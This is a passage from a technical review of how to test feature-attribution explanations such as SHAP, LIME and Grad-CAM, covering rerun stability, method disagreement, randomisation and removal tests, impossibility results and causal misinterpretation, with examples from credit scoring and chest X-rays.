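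Even so, the heatmaps from their ViT-B/16 transformer were nearly uniform. They measured how strongly each explanation concentrated on the chest. For the transformer, LIME and SHAP agreed fairly well (rank correlations of 0.51 to 0.62), but Grad-CAM agreed poorly with both (0.08 to 0.22). *A World Model of Radiologist Reading for Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), which applies Grad-CAM to another kind of transformer, cautions that the heatmaps do not guarantee accurate localization.

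Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks and found that rankings from convolutional networks do not reliably carry over to transformers. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ scored highest on most of the networks when tested on whether the heatmap fell inside a box around the object. A stricter test using the object's exact outline showed that most of this advantage came from the leniency of the box. Evidence is weaker still for models that combine images with text. Kibria, Lafond and Arslan (2025), in *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, reviewed research up to early 2024 and found that most evaluations of explanations for such models were not systematic.

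### Locating disease on chest X-rays

Medical researchers often test heatmaps by comparing them with areas that radiologists have marked. Chapagai and colleagues trained both of their networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. They counted a heatmap as a hit if its brightest point fell inside the marked area.

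| X-rays | Findings | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B/16 | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, with a second set of radiologists' marks | 520 | 57.5% | 38.1% | 88.8% |
| Stanford, all | 827 | 54.1% | 36.8% | – |
| NIH | 191 | 48.7% | 18.8% | – |
| Hanoi | 1,243 | 32.7% | 22.4% | – |

The radiologists' marks come from a benchmark published in 2022, in which Grad-CAM generally located findings better than six other heatmap methods. Its hit rate was still on average 29 per cent lower than the radiologists', and 66 per cent lower for lung lesions. It performed worst on small findings and those with complicated shapes.

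The averages also combine very different results for different diseases. DenseNet-121's heatmaps had a hit rate of 96 per cent for enlarged hearts in images from the NIH but 5 per cent for thickening of the lung lining in images from Hanoi. An enlarged heart is easy to locate because it is big and always in roughly the same place.

A heatmap can miss the object because the heatmap is wrong or because the network relied on something else. Draelos and Carin argue that overlap with the object should never be used to test an explanation, because when a network relies on a shortcut, a correct heatmap will miss the object. DenseNet-121 averages its maps before the last layer, so its misses cannot come from Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients. They must come from the coarse grid or from the network using other parts of the image. The transformer's misses could also come from Grad-CAM itself.

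A heatmap in the right place does not show that the label is correct either. For *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps and found that 95 at least partly matched the expected region. All 100 came from X-rays that the network had classified correctly, so the review could not show whether heatmaps look different when the network is wrong.

Chapagai and colleagues compared the two cases. Between 47 and 66 per cent of the findings their networks reported were false alarms, depending on the network and the site. DenseNet-121's heatmaps were about equally concentrated on the chest for correct findings and false alarms. In Hanoi, 57 per cent of the findings DenseNet-121 reported were false. Keeping the half whose heatmaps were most concentrated on the chest reduced that to 50 per cent, whereas keeping the half with the highest confidence reduced it to 42 per cent. At the NIH, selecting by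 heatmap raised the share of false alarms from 63.6 to 64.8 per cent.

Their measure is crude, because a heatmap centred on the wrong lung scores as well as one centred on the disease. They also did not test human readers, and a radiologist who compares the heatmap with the X-ray might catch errors that the measure misses.

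## Testing an explanation before relying on it

An auditor can't reliably tell from how an explanation looks whether it describes the model, but five checks give better evidence. Rerunning the explanation comes first because it takes minutes and requires nothing the auditor doesn't already have. Later checks may need the model's weights, its training data or a newly trained model.

| Check | Procedure | Measure | Sign of failure |
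|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Repeat the explanation at least five times with new seeds and new background records | Overlap between the top three features | The main features change |
| Compare methods | Explain the same output with a second method and the same reference | Shared features, their order and their signs | A difference that the methods' definitions do not account for |
| Randomise the model | Replace the trained weights with random ones and explain again | Rank correlation between the two explanations, keeping signs | The explanation barely changes |
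| Remove inputs | Replace the top-ranked features and query the model | Change in the score, compared with replacing random features | The top-ranked features matter no more than random ones |
| Use a known answer | Explain a model whose dependence on its inputs is known | Share of the true features recovered | Unused features rank high, or used ones are missing |

### Rerun with new seeds and background samples

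Hwang and colleagues measured how much SHAP values change when only the random draws differ. They used two lending datasets (German Credit and Give Me Some Credit), a diabetes dataset and US census data on income. They trained five kinds of model on each dataset, from single decision trees to FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data.

This process is random at two points, so they used two seeds. The model seed controls training, and the explainer seed determines which 100 records serve as background data. They varied one seed while holding the other fixed, ran each setting five times, and compared all ten pairs of runs for every test case.

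Changing the model seed generally altered the explanations more than changing the explainer seed on the two small datasets, and less on the two large ones. An auditor should choose which seed to vary based on the question. A dispute about a past decision concerns one trained model, so the auditor should vary only the explainer seed. If a lender retrains its model every quarter and wants to document how it usually behaves, the auditor should vary both.

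Hwang and colleagues' main measure is based on top-3 Jaccard overlap, which is the number of features in both runs' top threes divided by the number in at least one. If one run's top three are savings, checking account and credit amount, and another's are savings, checking account and credit history, the runs share two of four features, so the overlap is 2/4 = 0.5. Two lists of three can only score 1, 0.5, 0.2 or 0. Jaccard overlap ignores order within the lists, so they also used rank-biased overlap, which compares the lists at every depth and gives more weight to the top.

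The results below are for FT-Transformer, with the model held fixed and randomly chosen background records.

| Dataset | Records | Features | Pairs of runs with different top threes | Pairs of runs with a different top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| Census income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | – |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

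On German Credit and Diabetes, the top feature was fairly stable and most of the changes were among lower-ranked features. On Give Me Some Credit, the top feature differed across the five runs for 68 per cent of borrowers.

An auditor who looked only at the size of the differences would have missed this reordering, because a tiny change can make two features with nearly equal SHAP values swap places. Hwang and colleagues also calculated the straight-line distance between the lists of SHAP values, and almost no pair of runs exceeded the threshold they had set.

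In one severe case, the model gave a German Credit applicant a 94 per cent probability of being a bad credit risk. No two explanation runs produced the same top three features for that applicant, and two of the runs shared none of their top three.

| Feature | Median SHAP value | Range over five runs | Range of ranks | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1–4 | 3 |
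| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1–5 | 3 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1–6 | 3 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3–11 | 3 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2–5 | 2 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2–11 | 1 |

Hwang and colleagues suggest calling a feature part of the "stable core" if it reaches the top three in at least four of five runs. This applicant has no stable core. The median German Credit applicant has a stable core of three features, so this case is extreme, but a single run could not have shown that.

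The model's confidence is also not enough to judge whether an explanation is stable. Explanations were generally less stable for predictions between 40 and 60 per cent than for those below 10 or above 90 per cent. However, feature rankings also changed substantially for confident predictions, and on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, explanations of confident predictions were sometimes less stable than those of uncertain ones. This may be because the SHAP values for a confident prediction can all be small and close together, so that slight noise reorders them.

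Reruns take little time in an individual dispute. Hwang and colleagues needed 24 hours for 9,000 borrowers, or about ten seconds each, so five runs for one person take less than a minute. On Give Me Some Credit, using 1,600 background records instead of 100 cut the share of pairs with different top three features from 49 to 19 per cent. On Diabetes, using all the training records and every combination of features cut the share to zero. On German Credit, using all the training records still left a share of about 9 to 13 per cent for the neural networks, because each run sampled only 1,024 of the 65,536 combinations.

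Agreement between runs can also be misleading. SHAP gave very similar results from run to run when its background data was summarised with k-means. But for a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top three features differed from those obtained with the full training data in 89 per cent of comparisons, against 6 per cent when the background was a random sample of records.

### Compare methods that address the same question

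Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method to explain a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all said that raw values from different methods are not comparable. They instead compared which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

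Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of top features that two explanations have in common. In the example above, feature agreement is 2/3 while the Jaccard index is 0.5, so a report must name the measure it uses. Rank agreement also requires each shared feature to have the same position, sign agreement requires the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires both. The other two measures, rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, compare the order of features the analyst chooses.

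One study measured how much LIME, Kernel SHAP, Integrated Gradients and three simpler gradient methods disagreed. To limit sampling noise, it increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much, or used far more than earlier work recommended. The methods still disagreed. One test used a neural network trained on COMPAS data, which describe 4,937 US defendants by seven features and label each as high or low risk of reoffending. For some defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10 per cent of the top 11 words.

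LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed much better on photographs when both used the same image patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, had a correlation of 0.001 when compared pixel by pixel.

High agreement can mean little when there are few features. Two lists of five features chosen from seven must share at least three, so feature agreement can't fall below 0.6, and random lists average 0.71. An auditor should compare any score with the value expected by chance.

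Two explanations can disagree and both be correct. One interviewee had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another, which they called a clear disagreement, but both explanations could have been right. Suppose a linear model adds 20 points of risk for a late payment, and half the background applicants have one. For an applicant without a late payment, the gradient is +20, because adding one would raise the score by 20 points. The SHAP value is −10, because the applicant's clean record puts the score 10 points below the background average. The results for tabular data fit this explanation. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed strongly with the gradient multiplied by the input, but the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients disagreed strongly.

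Comparing two methods is therefore most informative when both use the same features, output and reference. For the toy lender's applicant, SHAP and Integrated Gradients both give 30 and 20 if the reference has neither problem. If they differed, the auditor would look for a coding error, too few integration steps or a model in which the path matters. For LIME, the comparison should also cover several kernel widths.

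In practice, people often settle disagreements by preference. Krishna and colleagues showed another 25 people, from universities and companies, pairs of explanations of the COMPAS network's predictions. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 67 per cent of the disagreements that involved it, compared with 7 per cent for the gradient multiplied by the input. A third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition. Intuition is a bad basis for choosing an explanation in an audit, because an explanation that correctly shows the model relying on something irrelevant will seem wrong.

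The paper also reports that 86 per cent of responses either used an arbitrary rule of thumb or gave no way to resolve disagreements. That figure is based on the 14 participants who said they encountered disagreements at work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no method and two proposed measuring fidelity.

### Randomise the model

If an explanation describes what a network has learned, destroying what it has learned should change the explanation. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one test, they replaced a network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back. In the other, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network to memorise them. They compared the new heatmaps with the originals, using networks that classified photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

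| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | Passed |
| Guided Backpropagation | Failed: heatmaps hardly changed when the weights were random |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Failed in the same way |
| Integrated Gradients | Mixed: the picture looked similar, but the signs were scrambled |

Guided Backpropagation computes a modified gradient, discarding negative values as it works back through the network. Adebayo and colleagues found that its heatmaps resemble the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that uses no trained model. An analyst might see the outline of a bird and conclude that the network recognised the bird, even though the outline comes from the photograph.

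Integrated Gradients has a related weakness. With a black reference, it gives a black background no credit whatever the network's weights are, so a white digit on black stays visible even when the weights are random. When Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the credits, the rank correlation between the original credits and those from the randomized network was high. When they kept the signs, it fell to about zero almost immediately. An auditor should therefore compare signed values and show positive and negative ones in different colours.

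#### Criticism of the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the result of this test depends on the images. If a picture contains only one object, a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, and correct heatmaps for the two will look alike. They built tasks that avoid this. In one, each picture showed two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation marked the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one, so it passed the test. The evidence consists mainly of example images and covers only two methods, but it shows that failing on single-object pictures does not prove that a method is faulty. Auditors can avoid the problem by testing on images with several objects.

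Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test to rank methods. A method that returned random dots unrelated to the model would get an excellent score, because two sets of dots would hardly resemble each other. They prove a version of this for SSIM, a common measure of image similarity.

Binder and colleagues also show that randomising some layers can leave much of a network's behaviour intact. ResNets have connections that carry information past a layer unchanged. When the researchers randomised one late layer of a ResNet, its scores for 1,000 labels remained strongly correlated with the original scores. A correct explanation should therefore stay similar, and a noisier method would look better only because it was noisier.

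They accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether the weights affect the explanation, which is a sensible use for it. If the heatmap does not change after the weights in every layer are randomized, the auditor should not rely on it to explain what the network learned. If it does change, the auditor has ruled out only one kind of failure.

The result of a randomisation test also depends on how similarity is measured. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a method whose heatmaps before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which alone would suggest a clear failure, but whose brightest tenth of patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give. Smooth heatmaps with no negative values tend to have a high cosine similarity even when their bright spots are in different places. *Playing the network backward* (2026) dropped SSIM because of the criticism by Binder and colleagues,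 and uses rank correlation alongside a measure of local structure.

The free software Quantus can run the test from the output backwards, from the input forwards or one layer at a time. The choice can change the result. In an example from *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025), shuffling any one of the first three layers reduced the correlation with the original heatmap to about 0.1, but shuffling only the fourth left it at 0.92.

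A tree-based credit model has no layers to randomise, but an auditor with the training data can shuffle the labels and train a new model. If an applicant's explanation is the same for both models, it reflects the applicant's data and not the lender's model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) tabulates published randomisation results for the main methods, but the entries for LIME, Kernel SHAP and TreeSHAP are blank.

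### Remove the top-ranked inputs

In a removal test, the auditor replaces the features that an explanation ranks highest, queries the model under audit again and records how much the score moves. For the toy applicant, clearing the debt moves the score most and changing job tenure doesn't move it, which confirms an explanation that ranks debt first and tenure last.

The drops need not equal the attributions. Sarpong and Commey describe a measure called infidelity, the average squared difference between the change an attribution predicts and the change that occurs. The infidelity of two explanations of the toy refusal is shown below, with the three possible changes weighted equally.

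| Change | Actual drop | Predicted by SHAP (30 and 20) | Predicted by LIME with a very narrow kernel (40 and 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the debt | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| Clear the late payment | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Clear both | 50 | 50 | 70 |
| Infidelity | | 67 | 133 |

SHAP has the better average, even though LIME predicts both single changes exactly and SHAP predicts neither. LIME would score better if the auditor tested only single changes. An infidelity above zero does not prove a mistake, because no sum of two fixed credits can represent the interaction. The lowest infidelity that any two numbers can achieve here is 44, with 33.3 for debt and 23.3 for the late payment.

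Images and text usually have too many inputs to test every combination. A deletion test removes inputs in order of attribution and records how quickly the model's score falls, while an insertion test starts from a blank or blurred input and adds them back. The two tests can rank attribution methods differently, as *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) notes, citing an earlier comparison. The auditor should decide in advance which test to use and also remove the same number of randomly chosen inputs for comparison.

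A fidelity score is hard to interpret without such a comparison. In *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026) audited SHAP and LIME on models that predict chronic malnutrition in Madagascar from 83 features. For one tree model, XGBoost, the fidelity score was about 0.62 whether they removed the top three features or 82 of the 83. They conclude that the model was so confident that the test no longer worked. Alternatively, the top three features may have accounted for the whole effect. Removing three random features would help distinguish these two possibilities.

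There is a more serious problem with their formula:

fidelity = 1 − |f(x) − f(x without the top features)| / |f(x)|

One paper measures an explanation's fidelity by removing its top-ranked features. It describes a score near 1 as a sign that the removal noticeably shifts the prediction, but its formula gives 1 when the prediction does not move. LIME's top three features for a neural network scored 0.984, which the paper takes as evidence that the network uses those features. By the formula, removing them changed the prediction by an average of 1.6 per cent. The paper then averages fidelity with stability to get a single Trust Score, which therefore rises when the top-ranked features matter less. An auditor who receives only such a score should ask for the raw predictions before and after removal.

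#### Altered inputs that look unlike real data

Every removal test has to replace what it removes with something else. A photograph with grey squares, or a loan file with average values in three fields, may be unlike anything in the training data. If the score falls, the auditor can't tell whether the cause was the loss of the information or the strangeness of the altered input.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed a remedy called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". ROAR removes the top-ranked share of pixels from every training and test image, trains a new model on the altered images and measures how far accuracy falls. Because of the retraining, the altered test images resemble the images the new model was trained on.

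*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied ROAR to small photographs and found that accuracy did not fall until the 70 per cent of pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked highest had been removed. Grad-CAM did much better. This may be partly because its heatmaps are smooth, so ROAR removes whole regions, whereas removing scattered pixels leaves neighbours that carry the same information. Smoothing another method's heatmaps also improved its result. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) warns against ranking methods by ROAR alone and recommends reporting how rough or smooth their heatmaps are.

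ROAR is of little use in a dispute about one decision, because the retrained model is not the one that made the decision. Suppose high debt and short job tenure always occur together, and a lender's model uses debt and ignores tenure. If the auditor deletes debt and retrains, the new model can use tenure instead and lose no accuracy. ROAR would then rate debt as unimportant, although debt decided the original case. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) makes the related point that ROAR measures what matters to a model's accuracy, not to a specific prediction.

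The better approach for a single decision is to keep the original model and replace the removed features with realistic values. Binder and colleagues replaced parts of photographs with blurred copies, which keep the colours but lose the texture. In a loan file, the auditor can use values from otherwise similar real applicants. Repeating the test with several kinds of replacement shows whether the conclusion depends on one of them. At least one kind should differ from what the explanation method used to fill in absent features, or the test will partly compare the method with its own assumptions.

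### Test on a model whose dependence is known

Because the previous checks never show what the right answer is, the auditor has to build a model for which it is known and run the same explanation software on that model with the same settings.

A written formula is the simplest model to test on. The auditor can put the toy lender's formula behind the same interface as the real model, run the real applicants' records through it and check whether the explanation assigns job tenure a score of zero. This takes minutes and catches coding errors such as mislabelled columns, but it is less informative about how well the method works on a large trained model.

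Testing with a planted shortcut comes closer to the real case. Sarpong and Commey describe a procedure for text classifiers. Researchers add to the training texts a word that gives away the label, train the model, confirm that it relies on the word, and then check whether the explanation ranks the word near the top. A similar test can work for a lender's model. Auditors keep the real applicants' files, create new labels with a known rule, and train the same type of model on the relabeled files.

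The confirmation step is essential because researchers know the rule that produced the labels but not what the model learned. If short tenure usually accompanies high debt, the trained model may rely on tenure, and an explanation that identifies tenure as important would then be correct. The auditor can check whether the model relies on tenure by changing only that value in a sample of files and rerunning the model.

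Yona and Greenfeld's two-object pictures are also this kind of test, since a network could be accurate on them only by attending to the right object. Researchers can also use known answers to check the tests themselves. On artificial data with known important features, a ranking that listed the useless features first correctly scored poorly on the ROAR benchmark.

A method that fails on a planted model should not be used on a similar real model without a good explanation for the failure. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because planted shortcuts are usually stronger and simpler than the patterns that real models learn. A pass is stronger evidence if the planted model is the same type as the audited model and has the same number of features, with the same correlations between them.

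### When the checks disagree

Before looking for a better method, the auditor should find out whether the failure comes from too little computation.

| Problem | Does more computation help? | What else to do |
|---|---|---|
| The top features change between runs | Usually, with more background records and more combinations | Report the spread that remains |
| Two features have nearly equal values | It settles their order, but the order means little | Report them as tied |
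| Runs agree, but the background is unsuitable | No | Justify the background and try another |
| Methods disagree after ample sampling | No | State what each method compares |
| The explanation survives random weights | No | Try images with several objects, then another method |
| Removal creates unrealistic inputs | No | Use several realistic replacements |
| The explanation changes when the model is retrained | No | In a dispute, use the saved model that made the decision |

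The written report should list every check and every method the auditor ran, including those that gave unwelcome results, with the settings and the measure for each. It should say which method and reference the auditor chose before seeing the results. Otherwise a reader can't rule out that the auditor tried several and kept the most convenient one. Averaging conflicting explanations doesn't help, because a gradient and a SHAP value measure different things and their average measures neither.

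The auditor should base the conclusion only on results that held up under testing. For the German Credit applicant, all six features in the table kept positive SHAP values in all five runs, so the auditor could report that each pushed the score in the same direction. The auditor could not name three main reasons for the prediction, because no feature reached the top three in more than three runs. More background records and combinations might settle the order. If they did not, the auditor should report the ranges and state that the order is unresolved. The auditor could then change the disputed entries in the applicant's file one at a time and report the model's output after each change.

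## How much an explanation proves about a model

More computation can remove sampling error from an attribution, but it doesn't change what the attribution measures. A SHAP value of 30 for debt is the average change in the score when debt is added, taken over orderings of the features. People often take it to mean that the score would fall if the applicant had slightly less debt, which may be wrong even if the 30 is exact.

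### Models that share an attribution

Suppose a lender scores applicants only on r, their debt as a share of income. The applicant has r = 0.5 and scores 30, and the reference applicant has no debt and scores 10. Any method whose credits add up to the difference must give debt 20 points. Here are three models that fit these facts:

| Model | Score at r = 0 | At 0.4 | At 0.5 | At 0.6 | Credit for debt | Gradient at 0.5 |
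|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: rises steadily | 10 | 26 | 30 | 34 | 20 | 40 |
| B: rises until r = 0.25, then stays level | 10 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| C: rises until r = 0.25, then falls | 10 | 34 | 30 | 26 | 20 | −40 |

Paying off a little debt lowers the applicant's score under A, leaves it unchanged under B and raises it under C. An analyst who knows only the 20 points can't tell which will happen.

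*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the problem extends to all methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the credits add up to the whole difference in output. It is linear if, when a model just adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the credit it would get on its own. The theorem shows that for any credit a feature might get, and any way the output might respond to small changes in that feature, there is a model that combines the two.

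Suppose an analyst must decide whether the score rises or falls with debt here, and answers "rises" 70 per cent of the time on seeing a credit of 20. The analyst is then right 70 per cent of the time for model A, where the score rises, and 30 per cent for model C, where it falls. These rates add up to 100 per cent, as they would for someone tossing a coin. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no rule based only on the attribution can guarantee a higher total.

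The theorem applies only if the possible models include functions made of straight pieces, which ordinary neural networks can represent, and some of the background data lie outside the range of changes in question. The features must also be continuous or have more than a few values, so the theorem does not cover the toy lender's yes-or-no inputs. It does not cover linear models either. For small enough changes, the plain gradient answers the question correctly, as the last column of the table shows.

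Conversely, models that treat a case identically can receive different attributions for it. *Explainability is Not a Game* describes two decision trees that predict how many extra-curricular activities a student will take up. Both predict one activity for every honours student. They differ only in their predictions for non-honours arts students, which are 4 or 7 in one tree and 2 or 3 in the other, depending on the student's home background. Because of this difference in predictions for other students, the exact SHAP value of honours status for an honours science student from an urban household is 0 in the first tree and 0.28 in the second.

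Bilodeau and colleagues' guarantee is a worst case over all the models in a class, so explanations of trained models might be more reliable. To check, they trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image, and changed single features by up to 10 per cent of their range. They tested how well each method predicted whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

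The first question put SHAP at a disadvantage because the test used only the credit and ignored whether the feature's value was above or below the background average. A clean payment record can have a negative SHAP value even though a late payment would raise the score, and the test would count that as a wrong answer. Integrated Gradients avoids this problem if the reference is each feature's minimum. It generally did better with that reference than with the average, but its results were still often close to chance, so the test's design does not explain the whole result.

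Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a change of up to 5 per cent in a feature can move the output by 1 per cent, and knows that the output never changes faster than the feature. Five random queries give a better than 90 per cent chance of detecting such a response, by their formula. For ten features that may act together, the same chance requires roughly 20,000 queries. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) also favours testing decisions directly, on the grounds that anyone able to test an explanation thoroughly will usually no longer need it.

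### What an explanation rules out

Direct testing relied on knowing a limit to how fast the model's output can change. Günther and colleagues show that explanations need similar background knowledge. They start with a class of functions the model might be, such as all decision trees. The model's prediction for one applicant rules out the functions that would give that applicant a different score, and the explanation then rules out those that would have a different explanation.

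They call an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model might do on other cases. More precisely, for a random sample of cases, there must be a nonzero chance that the explanation rules out some pattern of outputs that the prediction alone allowed. This is a low standard, since ruling out some behaviour in a tiny region around the applicant is enough. The explanations marked "No" below do not meet it even when computed exactly.

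| What the auditor knows about the model | Explanation | Informative? |
|---|---|---|
| It is linear | Gradient | Yes |
| It is smooth and very close to linear | Gradient | No |
| Its gradient has a known limit | Gradient | No |
| Its gradient and curvature both have known limits | Gradient | Yes |
| It is a decision tree of any depth | SHAP | No |
| It adds up one tree of any depth per feature | SHAP | No |
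| It is a decision tree with a known maximum depth | SHAP | Yes |

A small change to model A illustrates the second row. Adding a ripple of 0.1 × sin(1000r) changes the score by at most a tenth of a point, but makes the gradient swing between −60 and 140. An auditor who can't rule out such ripples learns nothing about other applicants from the gradient at one point.

A gradient supports a definite prediction about nearby inputs if there is a known limit on curvature, meaning how fast the gradient itself can change. Suppose the gradient of the score with respect to an input r is 40 at r = 0.5, and can change by at most 100 per unit of r. Lowering r by 0.1 must then lower the score by between 3.5 and 4.5 points.

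For trees, Günther and colleagues use the fact that an applicant's interventional SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with that applicant. When features such as income and debt are continuous, a randomly drawn applicant almost never shares an exact value with the first, so a deep enough tree can isolate each new applicant in a tiny leaf and give them any score without changing the first applicant's SHAP values. The argument fails if all features are yes-or-no, because applicants then share values.

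The sixth row is the most informative because SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly in models that add up a separate function of each feature. An auditor might learn that an income of 31,204 contributes 12 points more than average. But if the function for income can jump anywhere, the auditor still can't infer what an income of 31,205 would contribute.

A tree of depth three has at most eight leaves, so it can return at most eight different scores. Once the cases in a sample have used all the leaves, the tree can no longer produce arbitrary SHAP values. The positive result for shallow trees depends on this limit, but it is less reassuring for a typical credit model. Three hundred trees of depth six could be 1,800 levels deep when written as a single tree. The theorem still applies, but its proof uses a sample larger than the maximum number of leaves, and no real dataset could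 be that large.

Counterfactual explanations have the same weakness unless they give the closest input that changes the decision, which would mean that every closer input gets the original decision. Search software usually finds a nearby input without proving that it is the closest, so the result establishes the decision for that input only. A counterfactual test on an applicant's actual file still shows whether the tested change alters the decision for that file, but it doesn't show that similar files would give the same result.

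Günther and colleagues consider explanations reasonable aids for exploring data or finding bugs, where an occasional wrong lead does little harm. Their definition covers only what an explanation rules out with certainty. Many explanations together might make some functions improbable without excluding them, a possibility they leave to future research. Their results apply to tabular data, not images or text.

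### Evidence that a model is simple or smooth

An auditor who wants to draw conclusions about nearby cases should therefore ask the model's developer for more than the attribution. For a tree model, the useful facts are the number of trees, their depth, and any constraints on how the score may respond to a feature. A guarantee that risk never falls as debt rises would rule out model C above, but not model B. For a neural network, the developer would need to state limits on the network's gradient and curvature and explain how they were established.

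Günther and colleagues proved that a gradient becomes informative if it is known to be stable near the input, even when the rest of the model is complicated. If that stability isn't guaranteed, the auditor can test for it by querying the model at many points near the input and recomputing the explanation at each one, though this can miss small fluctuations between those points. Rerunning the explanation with new random seeds doesn't test stability near the input, because the input stays the same.

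A SHAP value of zero doesn't prove that a feature made no difference, even when the model is smooth. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, constructed models with a limit on how fast the output can change, and others that are smooth to any required degree, in which a deciding feature still gets a value of zero. In one family of examples, the credit for the irrelevant feature can be arbitrarily large while the deciding feature stays at zero. Knowing that a model is smooth does help an auditor predict its behaviour near a case.

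A model's owner can make such explanations look harmless, so the auditor should run them independently.

### Changing the file and changing the world

An auditor who lowers the debt figure in a file and reruns the model learns how the score responds to that entry. If the applicant pays off the debt from savings, both the debt and savings entries change, and the score may move differently. No experiment on the model can settle whether paying off the debt would make the applicant more likely to repay a new loan.

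Sarpong and Commey found published papers that confuse these questions. Some state that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the size of its attribution. That is false even as a claim about the model. In the toy lender example, the applicant's debt has a SHAP value of 30, but clearing the debt would lower the score by 40 points. Other papers treat a feature's rank in the model as its importance for the phenomenon being modeled. Sarpong and Commey say that this conclusion needs a separate, explicit causal model.

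In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, including Lundberg, simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription service, so they knew the true causes of renewal. They trained a tree model to predict who would renew, then compared SHAP values with the effects they had built into the simulation.

| Feature | SHAP: effect on predicted renewal | Actual effect on renewal |
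|---|---|---|
| Reporting more bugs | Raises it | None |
| A larger discount | Lowers it | Raises it slightly |
| More advertising to the customer | Raises it | None |
| A stronger economy | Raises it | Raises it |

SHAP described the model correctly in each row. Customers who needed the product used it more, ran into more bugs and reported them, and were also more likely to renew. Sales staff gave bigger discounts to customers who seemed likely to leave. The model had no measure of need, so it used bug reports and discounts as substitutes. The first row therefore doesn't show that adding bugs to the product would increase renewals.

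Advertising depended on how much customers used the product and how recently it had been upgraded. Both were also inputs to the model, but advertising summarised them in one number, so the model relied on it. The estimated effect was roughly right only for the economy, which was unrelated to the other features and to anything unmeasured.

Dillon and colleagues corrected the result for advertising with double machine learning. In this technique, one model predicts advertising from the features that might influence it, and another predicts renewal from the same features. The analyst then checks whether the two models' prediction errors are related. In the simulation, this test correctly found no evidence that advertising affected renewal. The technique works only if the analyst has measured the relevant influences, and the customers' need for the product was not measured.

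A model can use a cause of the outcome, a consequence of it, or something that merely shares a cause with it. All three can be equally useful for prediction, and attribution methods can't distinguish them (*Feature salience*, 2026). For example, a genetic mutation might raise the risk of a disease, while an abnormal blood test might result from it. Someone who knows the subject has to decide which is which. The same applies to shortcuts, since a heatmap can show that a network used a mark on an X-ray but not whether the mark has a legitimate connection with the disease.

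Recent work tries to estimate causal effects more automatically. In *FADO*, Masiak and Sejdinovic (2026) trained a network on artificial tables with known causal structure to estimate from a new table how setting a feature to a high or low value would change the outcome. They report better results than standard attribution methods on data with proxies and hidden common causes. An auditor relying on such an estimate would have to argue that the real data resembled the artificial tables. The estimate would also describe effects in the world, not the behavior of the lender's model, so it could not explain why the lender refused a particular applicant.

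### Rudin's case for interpretable models

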